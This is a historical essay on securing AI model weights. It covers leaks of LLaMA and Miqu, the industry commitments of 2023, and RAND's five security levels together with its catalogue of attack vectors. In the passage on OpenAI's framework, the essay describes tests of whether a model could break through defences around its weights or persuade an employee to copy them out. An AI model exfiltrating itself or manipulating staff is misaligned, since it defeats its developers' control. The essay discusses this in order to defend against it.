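### Little to steal, and a habit of sharing

The simplest explanation is that AI companies did not yet have much worth stealing. This is mostly convincing for 2018, when Zabel and Muehlhauser's estimate of 3 to 15 jobs suggests the field needed a handful of specialists. Companies would also have seen a theft as an ordinary business loss. One of Ladish and Heim's readers compared models to films and commercial software, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make and are easy to copy, and expected AI companies to buy insurance. Another replied that nobody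 would sell insurance against human extinction. Both had a point, and together their comments show why a sensible company might spend too little on security, since it would bear only a small part of the damage if a thief did something terrible with its model.

This explanation gets weaker with each year after 2020, when OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an interface and kept the weights private. It also leaves out how long security takes to build. Ladish and Heim warned that security is not easy to "tack on later", so a developer needs to start building it before it has something worth stealing.

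The habit of open publication surely mattered inside the laboratories, where people who expect to publish their methods have little reason to protect them. It explains less about why strategists such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom neglected lab security, since both worried about openness. It also can't explain why a funder that wanted to hire a security expert failed to find one.

### What the field studied, and who was in it

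Alignment researchers mostly worked on the behaviour of AI systems. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what a model can and will do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside it. The survey is only modest evidence that security was neglected. The research directions it asked about came from a review of technical alignment agendas, so enthusiasm for evaluations doesn't show what respondents thought of lab security. About 60% of them had also been in the field for less than two years, so they weren't there for most of the period from 2018 to 2022.

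People who are good at alignment and think it is the hardest part of the problem will work on it and hope that somebody else takes care of security. This explanation is more modest than the claim that an interest in AI's goals by itself leads people to ignore theft, and it is more plausible because Yudkowsky worried about both.

No survey covers alignment researchers in 2018, so it is hard to tell how many had security training. Two surveys from around that time cover the wider community that many of them belonged to. *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan, 2019) reports on 2,513 effective altruists, of whom 1,916 named the subjects they had studied. Computer science and mathematics were the most common, and philosophy came fifth, behind economics. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) is more relevant because it covers selected people who worked on the long-term future or were interested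 in doing so. About 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one. Rose sorted respondents by the type of work they seemed likely to do, with categories for technical AI work, AI policy, general policy and several kinds of research, but none for security.

Many of the field's members had technical degrees, so the common picture of a field full of philosophers is somewhat off. A computer science degree is a reasonable start for a career in security, and people often move into security from other jobs. In ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a survey by another professional association, 46% of respondents said more than half of their security staff had come from outside security. Alignment researchers could presumably have made the same move.

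They lacked practical experience, which takes time to acquire. In a May 2026 comment under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser wrote that a role such as information security expert more or less requires several years of experience. A mathematician who read the 2019 post and immediately changed careers would barely have been ready by 2022. In the meantime, the field had few people who could describe a secure laboratory or recognize a good candidate to build one. This lack of experience accounts for more of the failed search than any other explanation, and it would also explain why strategists who agreed about the danger took no further action.

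### Pay, governments and private conversations

High salaries elsewhere made the search harder, but money was probably not the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy had plenty, and its successor, Coefficient Giving, says it has directed over $5 billion since 2014. Pay in AI safety has since risen considerably. 80,000 Hours finds that even nonprofits and small companies can match salaries in other security jobs, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, advertised a security post in San Francisco at $214,000 to $280,000 on the same Opportunities Board. The shortage has continued even so. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists AI information security among the areas where gaps remain, mainly because of a lack of promising applications.

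There is little evidence that people assumed governments would take care of security. The reader who thought that only a state could resist a state may have spoken for others, and anyone who believed that might have seen no point in a private effort. But many people in technology wanted to keep their distance from the military. In the summer of 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a computer vision project of the US Department of Defense, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They were a small minority of Google's staff, and they were objecting to work for the Pentagon, which is different from refusing its help against spies. Yudkowsky's doubts were more relevant, because he feared that a project would lose its independence by accepting military protection. If anything, such attitudes would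 have made companies slow to ask for help they needed.

The last explanation is that people did discuss security, but in private. Yudkowsky's requirements went unpublished for four and a half years. Open Philanthropy had been searching for sixteen months before Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about it, and they wanted recruits who were discreet and comfortable with confidential work. There are good reasons for discretion, since a public list of an organization's weaknesses helps attackers. But nobody can measure how much private discussion took place, and the lack of public writing does not prove there was much.

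Private discussion is also a poor way to recruit from another profession. A security engineer at a bank in 2018 had almost no way to find out that AI researchers were worried about spies. In 2019 the same engineer would have learned of Open Philanthropy's search only if they, or someone they knew, read an internet forum for effective altruists.

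## A leaked model and the first public commitments, 2023

In February 2023, Meta began sending a family of language models called LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, the models leaked and anyone could download them. Nobody seems to have broken into Meta's systems, but the leak gave people outside AI safety a real case to argue about. Later that year, leading AI companies made their first public promises to protect model weights.

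### The LLaMA leak

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and matched or outperformed much larger models, including GPT-3, in benchmark tests. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let the public use their newest models only through an interface, whereas Meta gave out the model files. Academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government or civil society could apply for them. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta promised to judge applications case by case, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research.

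On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The size of the files was not much of an obstacle either. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA takes up about 130 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about 17 minutes.

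Meta tried to limit the spread. It sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a copyright takedown request for one user's copy, and that copy went offline. The head of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, warned users not to upload the weights. As with a published model, these steps did not affect the copies people had already saved.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supported openness and made a similar complaint, that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence. Stanford researchers who had built the chatbot Alpaca on LLaMA, for example, were holding back Alpaca's weights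 while they talked to Meta.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak (US Senate, 2023). They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note from a swindler posing as someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT would refuse. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own machines. They also doubted that Meta could call the release a leak, since it should have known that the files would spread with so few protections.

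The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many researchers have access. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the files private, the chance of at least one leak would still have been 63 per cent.

Some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. In July Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, so it had no need to guard them.

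The known harm from the leak was modest. The senators' examples of what people had done with LLaMA included automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. The modest harm is some evidence that the early alarm was excessive, but LLaMA could not have helped anyone much with a biological weapon, so its leak is a poor guide to what would happen if someone stole a model that could.

### The Mistral leak and theft by states

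In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, and early testers found that it matched or beat the best open model from Mistral, a French AI company, in most tests. Some users wondered whether Mistral had leaked it deliberately. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, chief executive Arthur Mensch said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had built it by retraining Llama 2, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

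The leaked copy was quantized, meaning its weights were stored less precisely to save space. At four bits per weight instead of sixteen, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35. The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner recognize a copy. A watermark can help a company find out who leaked a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

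Both developers had let the files leave their own machines, and in the Mistral case the leaker worked for a customer who had them legitimately. The leaks are therefore good evidence that licences and approval forms don't keep weights private once many outsiders hold them. They are almost no evidence about whether a state could steal weights from a company that keeps them on its own servers, since anyone could download LLaMA from a torrent without using a zero-day.

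Public leaks are also a poor way to estimate how often secret thefts happen. The public learned of both cases because somebody published the files, which a spy would have no reason to do. Even a break-in that a company detects can stay private. For example, the public did not hear about a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI until 2024.

### Recruits and security chiefs

In April 2023, a month after the LLaMA leak, 80,000 Hours added information security to the careers it recommended most highly. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* argued that however careful the developers of advanced AI or biotechnology were, hackers could pass their work to far more reckless people. AI companies had often told 80,000 Hours that security roles were very important and hard to fill. The article also considered the career a low-risk choice, because someone who never found a job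 at an AI company would still have skills that other employers wanted.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the argument more forcefully in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, later excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said he had tried to imagine ways the future could go well, and almost all of them required that nobody evil steal the weights. If governments licensed AI developers and could impose only one requirement, he would choose security.

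Wiblin objected that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the cost of a theft to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations sometimes fail, and that a delay of several months might give the developer time to build something better. A state that can steal a model may still be caught, and other countries could punish it.

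Karnofsky's point about delay holds more strongly for a rival than for a terrorist, who, as Nevo argued, doesn't need the newest model. Karnofsky's other points apply to both, since neither gains anything from a failed theft.

Anthropic hired its first chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, in the same month that 80,000 Hours changed its advice. Clinton had spent more than a decade at Google, most recently leading infrastructure security for the Chrome browser, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*. There he worked on defending against advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and well-funded attackers, often states, who stay hidden in a network for a long time. At Anthropic he was also responsible for physical security and general IT, according to his OASIS (2025) candidate biography.

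Clinton later became deputy to Vitaly Gudanets, who had been security chief at Netflix for nearly four years and had spent over a decade at Google, as Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. Vijay Bolina, security chief at Google DeepMind, had held the same post at Blackhawk Network, a payments company. In 2024 OpenAI hired its security chief, Dane Stuckey, from the same post at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies.

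These four were established security professionals who moved into AI, the kind of people Open Philanthropy had failed to find. The companies' jobs were easier to fill because they could offer a post that the profession recognized and a large team to run.

### What the experts agreed on

Researchers at GovAI, including Lennart Heim, asked specialists that spring what companies trying to build AGI should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, report that they invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May. About half the respondents worked at the companies, and most of the others were in academia, think tanks or nonprofits. Clinton took part, as did Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and RAND's Jason Matheny. The survey contained 50 statements, 20 of them optional, which is why some items have fewer answers. The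 items most relevant to security were:

| What the companies should do | Agreed somewhat or strongly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have a plan for responding to security incidents | 38 of 39 | 97.4% |
| Take adequate measures against state or industrial espionage | 37 of 38 | 97.4% |
| Share information about threats and incidents with each other | 35 of 38 | 92.1% |
| Match security to their models' capabilities, eventually equalling or exceeding intelligence agencies | 45 of 51 | 88.2% |
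| Require at least two people for critical decisions about models | 32 of 38 | 84.2% |
| Check the backgrounds of directors, senior executives and key employees | 31 of 38 | 81.6% |
| Contain dangerous models, for example by cutting them off from networks | 41 of 51 | 80.4% |
| Comply with information security standards, adapted to AGI | 40 of 51 | 78.4% |
| Track all copies of powerful models' weights | 30 of 39 | 76.9% |

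The support for security to match an intelligence agency's is striking because no AI company had anything like it. But the statements gave no dates or budgets, so agreeing committed respondents to little. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement across the survey. Hardly anyone would object to "adequate measures" against spies, and two people who agreed could have very different measures in mind.

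Seven of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know" to the item on security standards, while only one did so to the item on matching intelligence agencies. The standards item gave ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework as examples, and Schuett and colleagues think these may have been too specific. If so, some leading experts on AGI safety were ready to ask for security as strong as an intelligence agency's without knowing the standards that security professionals routinely use. This is understandable, since they were chosen for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, but it suggests that the field needed someone to turn its security goals into specific measures.

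### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The third was to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from hackers and insiders. Each company would limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep them in an "appropriately secure environment".

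Security was fairly easy to agree on. In another interview that 80,000 Hours excerpted, Wiblin suggested that national security officials and people worried about extinction could both support strict cybersecurity for frontier models. Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI policy at the White House, agreed.

The clause required little of companies. It covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 fell outside it. It did not define "appropriately secure", specify which attackers a company should be able to stop, or provide for anyone to check compliance. The standard for insider threats was the protection that a company already gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those poorly could comply while protecting its weights just as poorly. Meta could also continue publishing weights, because the clause covered only those that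 a company chose to withhold.

Still, seven competitors had publicly accepted that weights needed special protection. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing good practice. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* suggests that the White House's support for sharing information may have eased fears that such cooperation would break antitrust law.

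Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, published on 25 July 2023, was more specific. Anthropic wanted "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Large technology companies already worked this way, and Anthropic thought that smaller AI companies could too.

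Nevo's hypothetical company of fifty employees shows how much this might help. The chance that at least one of them is untrustworthy is about 64 per cent, but the chance of at least two is only about 26 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. A foreign service that had recruited both could introduce them, so the benefit is smaller against states.

Anthropic also proposed that governments write such practices into their contracts with AI and cloud companies. US software firms had invested heavily in meeting federal security standards after a 2021 executive order, because they wanted to keep their government customers. Anthropic was still putting its own recommendations into practice when it published them.

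### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, went further by making security a condition of training. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and promised to defend ASL-2 models against opportunistic attackers.

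A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would count a model as dangerous even if it became dangerous only after further adjustment, provided that adjustment cost less than 1% as much as training the model. This rule accounted for theft, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards for less than that. A model would therefore need the same security even if it refused to help.

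Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would make its security strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could not do so "without significant expense". If a model came close to the ASL-3 threshold before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and the chief executive and the security chief would be among those deciding whether to delete them. Anthropic planned to test models for the threshold after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, with warning signs set low enough to leave a sixfold margin. Later versions of the policy changed many of these terms.

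People from both fields helped write it. Anthropic credited the general framework to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, and based the security measures on a forthcoming RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and others. For ASL-3, these measures included central storage for the weights, access through managed interfaces instead of downloads, decoy systems to catch intruders, and an internal team that would try to break in.

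The policy's main gap was in what it required against states. Anthropic gave no figure for "significant expense", and $10 million, Nevo's later estimate for a routine state operation, is very little for a large government, though a lot for most criminals. A footnote also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic openly left protection against these groups, and full protection against states, to higher levels that it had not yet defined. The first detailed policy therefore did not promise to stop the attackers who worried Yudkowsky most.

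### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI would rate each model's risk, both with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The rating without safeguards would determine how much security the model needed, which makes sense for the same reason as Anthropic's 1% rule.

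OpenAI promised to harden its security to prevent exfiltration once a model reached a high rating in any area, or once OpenAI forecast that it would. It wrote that this "might require" limiting access to a named list of people, running the model only in restricted environments, or giving security controls a higher priority. It mentioned particular attackers only in an example about a highly persuasive model, where they would probably include foreign disinformation groups. OpenAI's security team would choose the measures and judge whether they were good enough, although outside auditors would check OpenAI's ratings of the models.

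OpenAI also considered the risk that a model might steal its own weights. A model that could copy them out past existing security would count as a critical risk. The sample tests included whether a model could break through any important layer of defence around its weights and whether it could persuade an employee to copy them somewhere else. Alignment researchers would have recognized this problem more readily than most security teams, which were used to defending files that could not act on their own.

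Neither company's documents made clear how much security was enough. "Hardened" could mean protected against a teenager or against a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic distinguished between types of attackers but had not said what each could do or which measures would stop them. It promised a fuller list of its own measures after RAND published its report.

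## RAND's five security levels, 2024

In the spring of 2024, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report Anthropic had been waiting for. RAND announced it on 30 May in a newsletter item, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by what they can do and describes a level of security that should stop each class. A company that had promised "hardened" security could now specify which attackers it expected to keep out.

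RAND wanted to give AI developers and policymakers a "shared language". The general security frameworks that companies already used let each organization decide how much protection it needed. RAND thought this was reasonable for a company that mainly risks its own money. It works less well if a theft could harm everyone else, because the public is then exposed to one security team's odd judgement.

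When an interim version appeared in 2023, Sella Nevo had explained the urgency. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he called it "eminently plausible" that models would matter significantly to national security within two years, for example because they might help with biological weapons. His forecast held up fairly well, since by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out such help.

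### The people behind it

Nevo and five co-authors worked on the report for more than a year. They interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion), of whom 22 came from security and ten were AI experts. Six of the AI experts held senior posts at frontier companies, and the other four had worked at one before becoming independent. The interviewers asked which attacks AI companies were overlooking and which defences they should prioritise. They then showed people draft estimates, collected corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate in person. They also drew on several hundred written sources, including academic papers, government documents and press reports.

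The acknowledgements include people from both AI safety and information security, among them the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving; Anne Neuberger, then the US deputy national security adviser for cyber; and Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's security chief. RAND also thanked Lennart Heim and Holden Karnofsky for help with editing, reviewing or strategy. One of the two peer reviewers worked at RAND and the other at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington.

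The alignment community had already thought about theft before security professionals brought it this report. People worried about catastrophic risk helped pose the question of how to prevent it and helped fund Nevo's centre at RAND, but they could not have answered the question by themselves. Yudkowsky had written in 2017 that an adequate project should be able to resist a major government, but he wrote only a few lines on how to do so, while RAND's interviewees included people who knew how governments break in.

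### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | Roughly what the operation involves | Budget | Typical cases | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual criminals, and low-priority work by hacker groups | SL2 |
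| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Major crime groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | A hundred people with varied skills, for a year, with a state's help | $10 million | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the strongest states | SL5 |

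The classes describe operations, and the same intelligence service can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that OC4 is like a country's army and OC5 like its special forces. RAND estimates that the strongest states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. At the full OC4 budget, a hundred would cost $1 billion, as much as a single OC5 operation. The estimate is believable, since the US Department of Defense alone set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. It means that an AI company could face a serious attack without being near the top of a foreign government's list of targets.

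If anything, the budgets understate what states can do. A criminal who wants to hack a web browser may have to buy an exploit, but an intelligence service that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost. RAND therefore warned against judging a system's security by the cost of building an attack from scratch.

Insiders fit awkwardly on a scale that runs from weak to strong, because a researcher who decides to steal a model may have little money and no hacking skill. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because both can get past a company's first defences and defending against either costs about the same. As a result, a company that stops at SL2 has no particular protection from its own staff. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

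### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker might get to the files, and grouped them into nine categories. To list a method, RAND required evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It made exceptions if several experts testified to cases that were not public, or if most of those who commented thought a new method was likely to work soon. The second exception applied mostly to attacks on AI software.

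| Category | Methods | A past case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
| Compromising passwords and other credentials | 4 | Hackers took personnel records from the US government with a subcontractor's login |
| Undermining the system that controls access | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned a maker of cipher machines and weakened its products |
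| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | An employee of Heathrow Airport dropped a USB stick in the street with plans for protecting the Queen |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Someone slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, which developers use to train models |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | The CIA put microphones below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of its cipher machine |
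| Physical access | 7 | Soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | Hackers reached the payment systems of the retailer Target through its air-conditioning contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001 |

Most people would call only about half of these categories hacking, and a company can defend very well against one and still lose its weights through another. The attack on SolarWinds, whose software helps businesses manage their networks, is an example. As Nevo described it to Rodriguez and Harris, hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company and hid a way into its customers' systems in its software updates. About 18,000 organizations installed the updates. The hackers picked out more than 200 of them, including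 Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months before anyone noticed. The victims had installed an update from a supplier they trusted, which security staff normally tell people to do.

RAND expected the list to be incomplete, because intelligence services have sometimes known about whole kinds of attack long before anyone else. In the late 1980s, academic researchers published a technique called differential cryptanalysis, which could break most ciphers of the time. IBM later revealed that its own researchers had found the technique by 1974 and that the US National Security Agency had already known about it. Governments learned around the Second World War that electronic equipment leaks information through its electromagnetic emissions, but the first unclassified paper on the subject didn't appear until 1985. A company can't design a specific defence against an attack it has never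 heard of, so it can only reduce the number of places where such an attack might work and put several unrelated obstacles in its way.

### How the experts scored the attacks

The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, and RAND turned their estimates into scores from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from a chance of up to 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. The scores are for a hypothetical attack on an average technology company with only SL1 security, by the member of the class who is best at that method.

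An attack succeeds if it completes one step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't get them. Tricking employees into giving something away, for example, got a 3 for amateurs, a 4 for OC2 and a 5 for every class above that. Bribery got a 1 for the two weakest classes and a 4 for OC3. Training a spy to apply for a job at the company got a 1 for the three weakest classes, a 3 for routine state operations and a 5 for top-priority ones.

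RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at each level. If a class of attacker scores more than 1 on a method, the matching security level should include a defence against that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for all attackers up to OC3 and more than 1 for states, so they matter only at SL4 and SL5. (The number given in a summary chart is "about a dozen".) These methods include using a large stock of zero-days, planting flaws in widely used security products, getting a trained candidate hired, and gaining power over the company, for instance by investing in it.

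This may be the most useful finding for a company whose security team has only dealt with criminals. Recruiters don't normally consider that a brilliant applicant could be part of an attack, and finance departments are unlikely to tell the security chief about a generous new investor. Both would need to do so for the company to keep out a state.

A method that scores 1 can still work up to one time in five, so the cut-off is less reassuring than it looks. If an attacker had, hypothetically, a 5% chance of stealing the weights on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. A company that catches the first one will probably fix the weakness it exposed, which lowers the overall chance of theft, but an attacker who goes undetected will know more the next time.

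RAND acknowledged that repeated attempts make theft more likely. But it defined an SL4 system as one that can likely stop "most standard operations" by leading states, and a system that stopped 95% of them would surely qualify. If a state can run a hundred such operations a year, and several states want the same model, the company's weights could be stolen fairly soon while its system still met SL4. The levels describe how a system would probably fare against one attack, so a company that wants to know whether its weights will still be secret in three years also has to guess how many attacks there will be.

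### What changes from level to level

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Nevo counted 167 recommended measures in all, seven of which the team considered both urgent and achievable within about a year. Some of the main differences are:

| Level | Who can reach the weights | Checks on staff | Where the weights are | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Basic security training | Mostly on ordinary cloud servers | None specified |
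| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team, who log in with a physical key | Regular training and fake phishing emails | Only on servers, never on laptops | None specified |
| SL3 | A limited number of people, through interfaces that make copying hard | Background checks for everyone, and screening every six months for people with access | In a few central places, on machines with no other use | 2 |
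| SL4 | As SL3, and no two people can get to the machines without further approval | A programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff | In a physically separate installation with hardware limits on what leaves | 4 |
| SL5 | As SL4, and nobody works on the system alone | Bodyguards and counterintelligence help for key people | On a completely isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices | 8 |

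SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of things that any well-run technology company should do already. The hard part of SL2 is doing them everywhere, since one forgotten server may be enough to let an attacker in. At SL3 a company has to assume that somebody hostile is already inside. At SL4 it enforces the most important rules in hardware instead of relying on software. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. It says a system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

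#### Access and staff

Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people could read the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. Many of them had good reasons for this access, because developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers work directly with the model. Giving fewer people access would stop some of that work, so for SL3 RAND proposes letting people use the weights without being able to copy them.

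*Securing AI Model Weights* offered three ways for staff to work with weights while limiting the risk of theft. Staff can use functions that the security team has checked, much as customers can query a model without seeing its weights. They can run any code they like on a secure server that strictly limits how much output it returns. Or they can work freely with the weights in a sealed room, as long as no storage device leaves it. RAND suggested limits of 100 people for the restricted server, 50 for the sealed room, and 20 for permission to make copies. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code.

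Checks on staff also tighten at SL3, the level at which bribery becomes likely to work. RAND cited a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40% of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND therefore wanted companies to teach people what to look for and make it easy to report.

Loyal employees are at risk as well. RAND pointed out that a spy can hide being one and choose a story to suit the target. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might meet someone who claims to be exposing them, and an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear of a plan to slow it down. This is especially uncomfortable for AI safety, because many people in the field strongly hold these views.

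Among the personnel requirements, those for the security team increase the most. At SL1 the team may be one person. At SL3 it should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and at least one should have personally dealt with hackers as capable as a state's. At SL4 it should have about a hundred people, at least ten of them with such experience, and the power to overrule product managers. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it plausible that all work on catastrophic risks might one day need more than 75 security specialists. By RAND's estimate, a single company would need more than that to resist routine state operations.

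#### Confidential computing

Companies have long encrypted files in storage and in transit. But a computer has to decrypt a large model's weights to run it, so an intruder who controls the computer can wait until then to steal them.

Confidential computing is a way to close this gap. The chip has a sealed area that holds the decryption key and runs only code the company has approved and signed. The chip decrypts the weights and calculates the model's answer inside this area, and only the answer comes out. If everything works, even an administrator with full control of the server never sees the weights.

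The experts liked this idea more than almost any other, and their agreement surprised Nevo. RAND placed it at SL4 and wrote that it was nearly ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The only AI chip that supported it, Nvidia's H100, was not meant to withstand someone with physical access. The technique also can't help if a spy is among the people who approve the code, or if a customer trains a rival model on the model's answers. Nevo called it an "incredible step forward" but told companies not to fool themselves that it would make them fully secure.

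#### Isolation

At SL4 the weights are kept in their own installation, which might be one machine or a whole data centre. Everything going in or out passes through simple, specialized hardware that can't run an intruder's code. At SL5 the company would train its models on a network with no outside connection, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave it.

Such a network can't serve customers, so RAND proposed a new device for that purpose, modelled on the tamper-resistant boxes that already guard some of the internet's most important encryption keys. The device would hold the weights and answer questions, but nobody could extract the weights from it. RAND knew of no such device for AI and left many design questions open, such as how hundreds of them would work together quickly enough to run a large model. This is one reason RAND wrote that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and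 one reason others later set out to write a fuller standard for SL5.

Isolated networks are also less isolated than the name suggests. Many of the US government's classified networks run software that constantly tries to contact the internet, to confirm that no connection exists. One expert told RAND that unintended connections still occurred about 300 times a year. The best-known attack on an isolated network is Stuxnet, malicious software that entered an Iranian nuclear facility on USB sticks and destroyed centrifuges. Nevo still thought isolation was well worth having because it makes attacks much harder.

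#### Independent layers

RAND asked for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they breach any of them, the whole system fails.

The number of layers doubles because extra layers do a lot to stop an attacker who finds each one difficult, though they do much less against one who doesn't. To use made-up odds, an attacker who beats each layer half the time gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. An attacker who beats each layer 90% of the time gets through two layers 81% of the time and eight layers 43%. The strongest states may well beat ordinary commercial products that easily, which is why RAND wanted better layers at the top levels as well as more of them.

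### How slowly a terabyte can leave

Limiting the rate of output makes model weights slow to steal because the files are large. For example, a one-terabyte file, which is eight trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives a competent security team much longer to notice the theft.

RAND suggested a much stricter limit at SL4. Total output in a year should be no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, so a full copy would take 20 years. The company would enforce this with hardware, such as cables that can't carry more. Nevo estimated that nobody can read more than about 100 bits per second, so in principle a limit low enough to make stealing the weights impractical should hardly slow a researcher who only wants to look at results.

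This proposal led to some of the experts' most heated arguments. Some thought it would be extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would severely harm that work without stopping thieves.

Researchers also use charts, and a chart sent as a picture uses far more data than the few numbers behind it. Common tools for debugging and interpretability are designed to read all the weights. Nevo admitted that sending charts would be a pain. He thought better software, which would still have to be written, would solve much of the problem, for example by sending the numbers and drawing the chart on the researcher's own computer.

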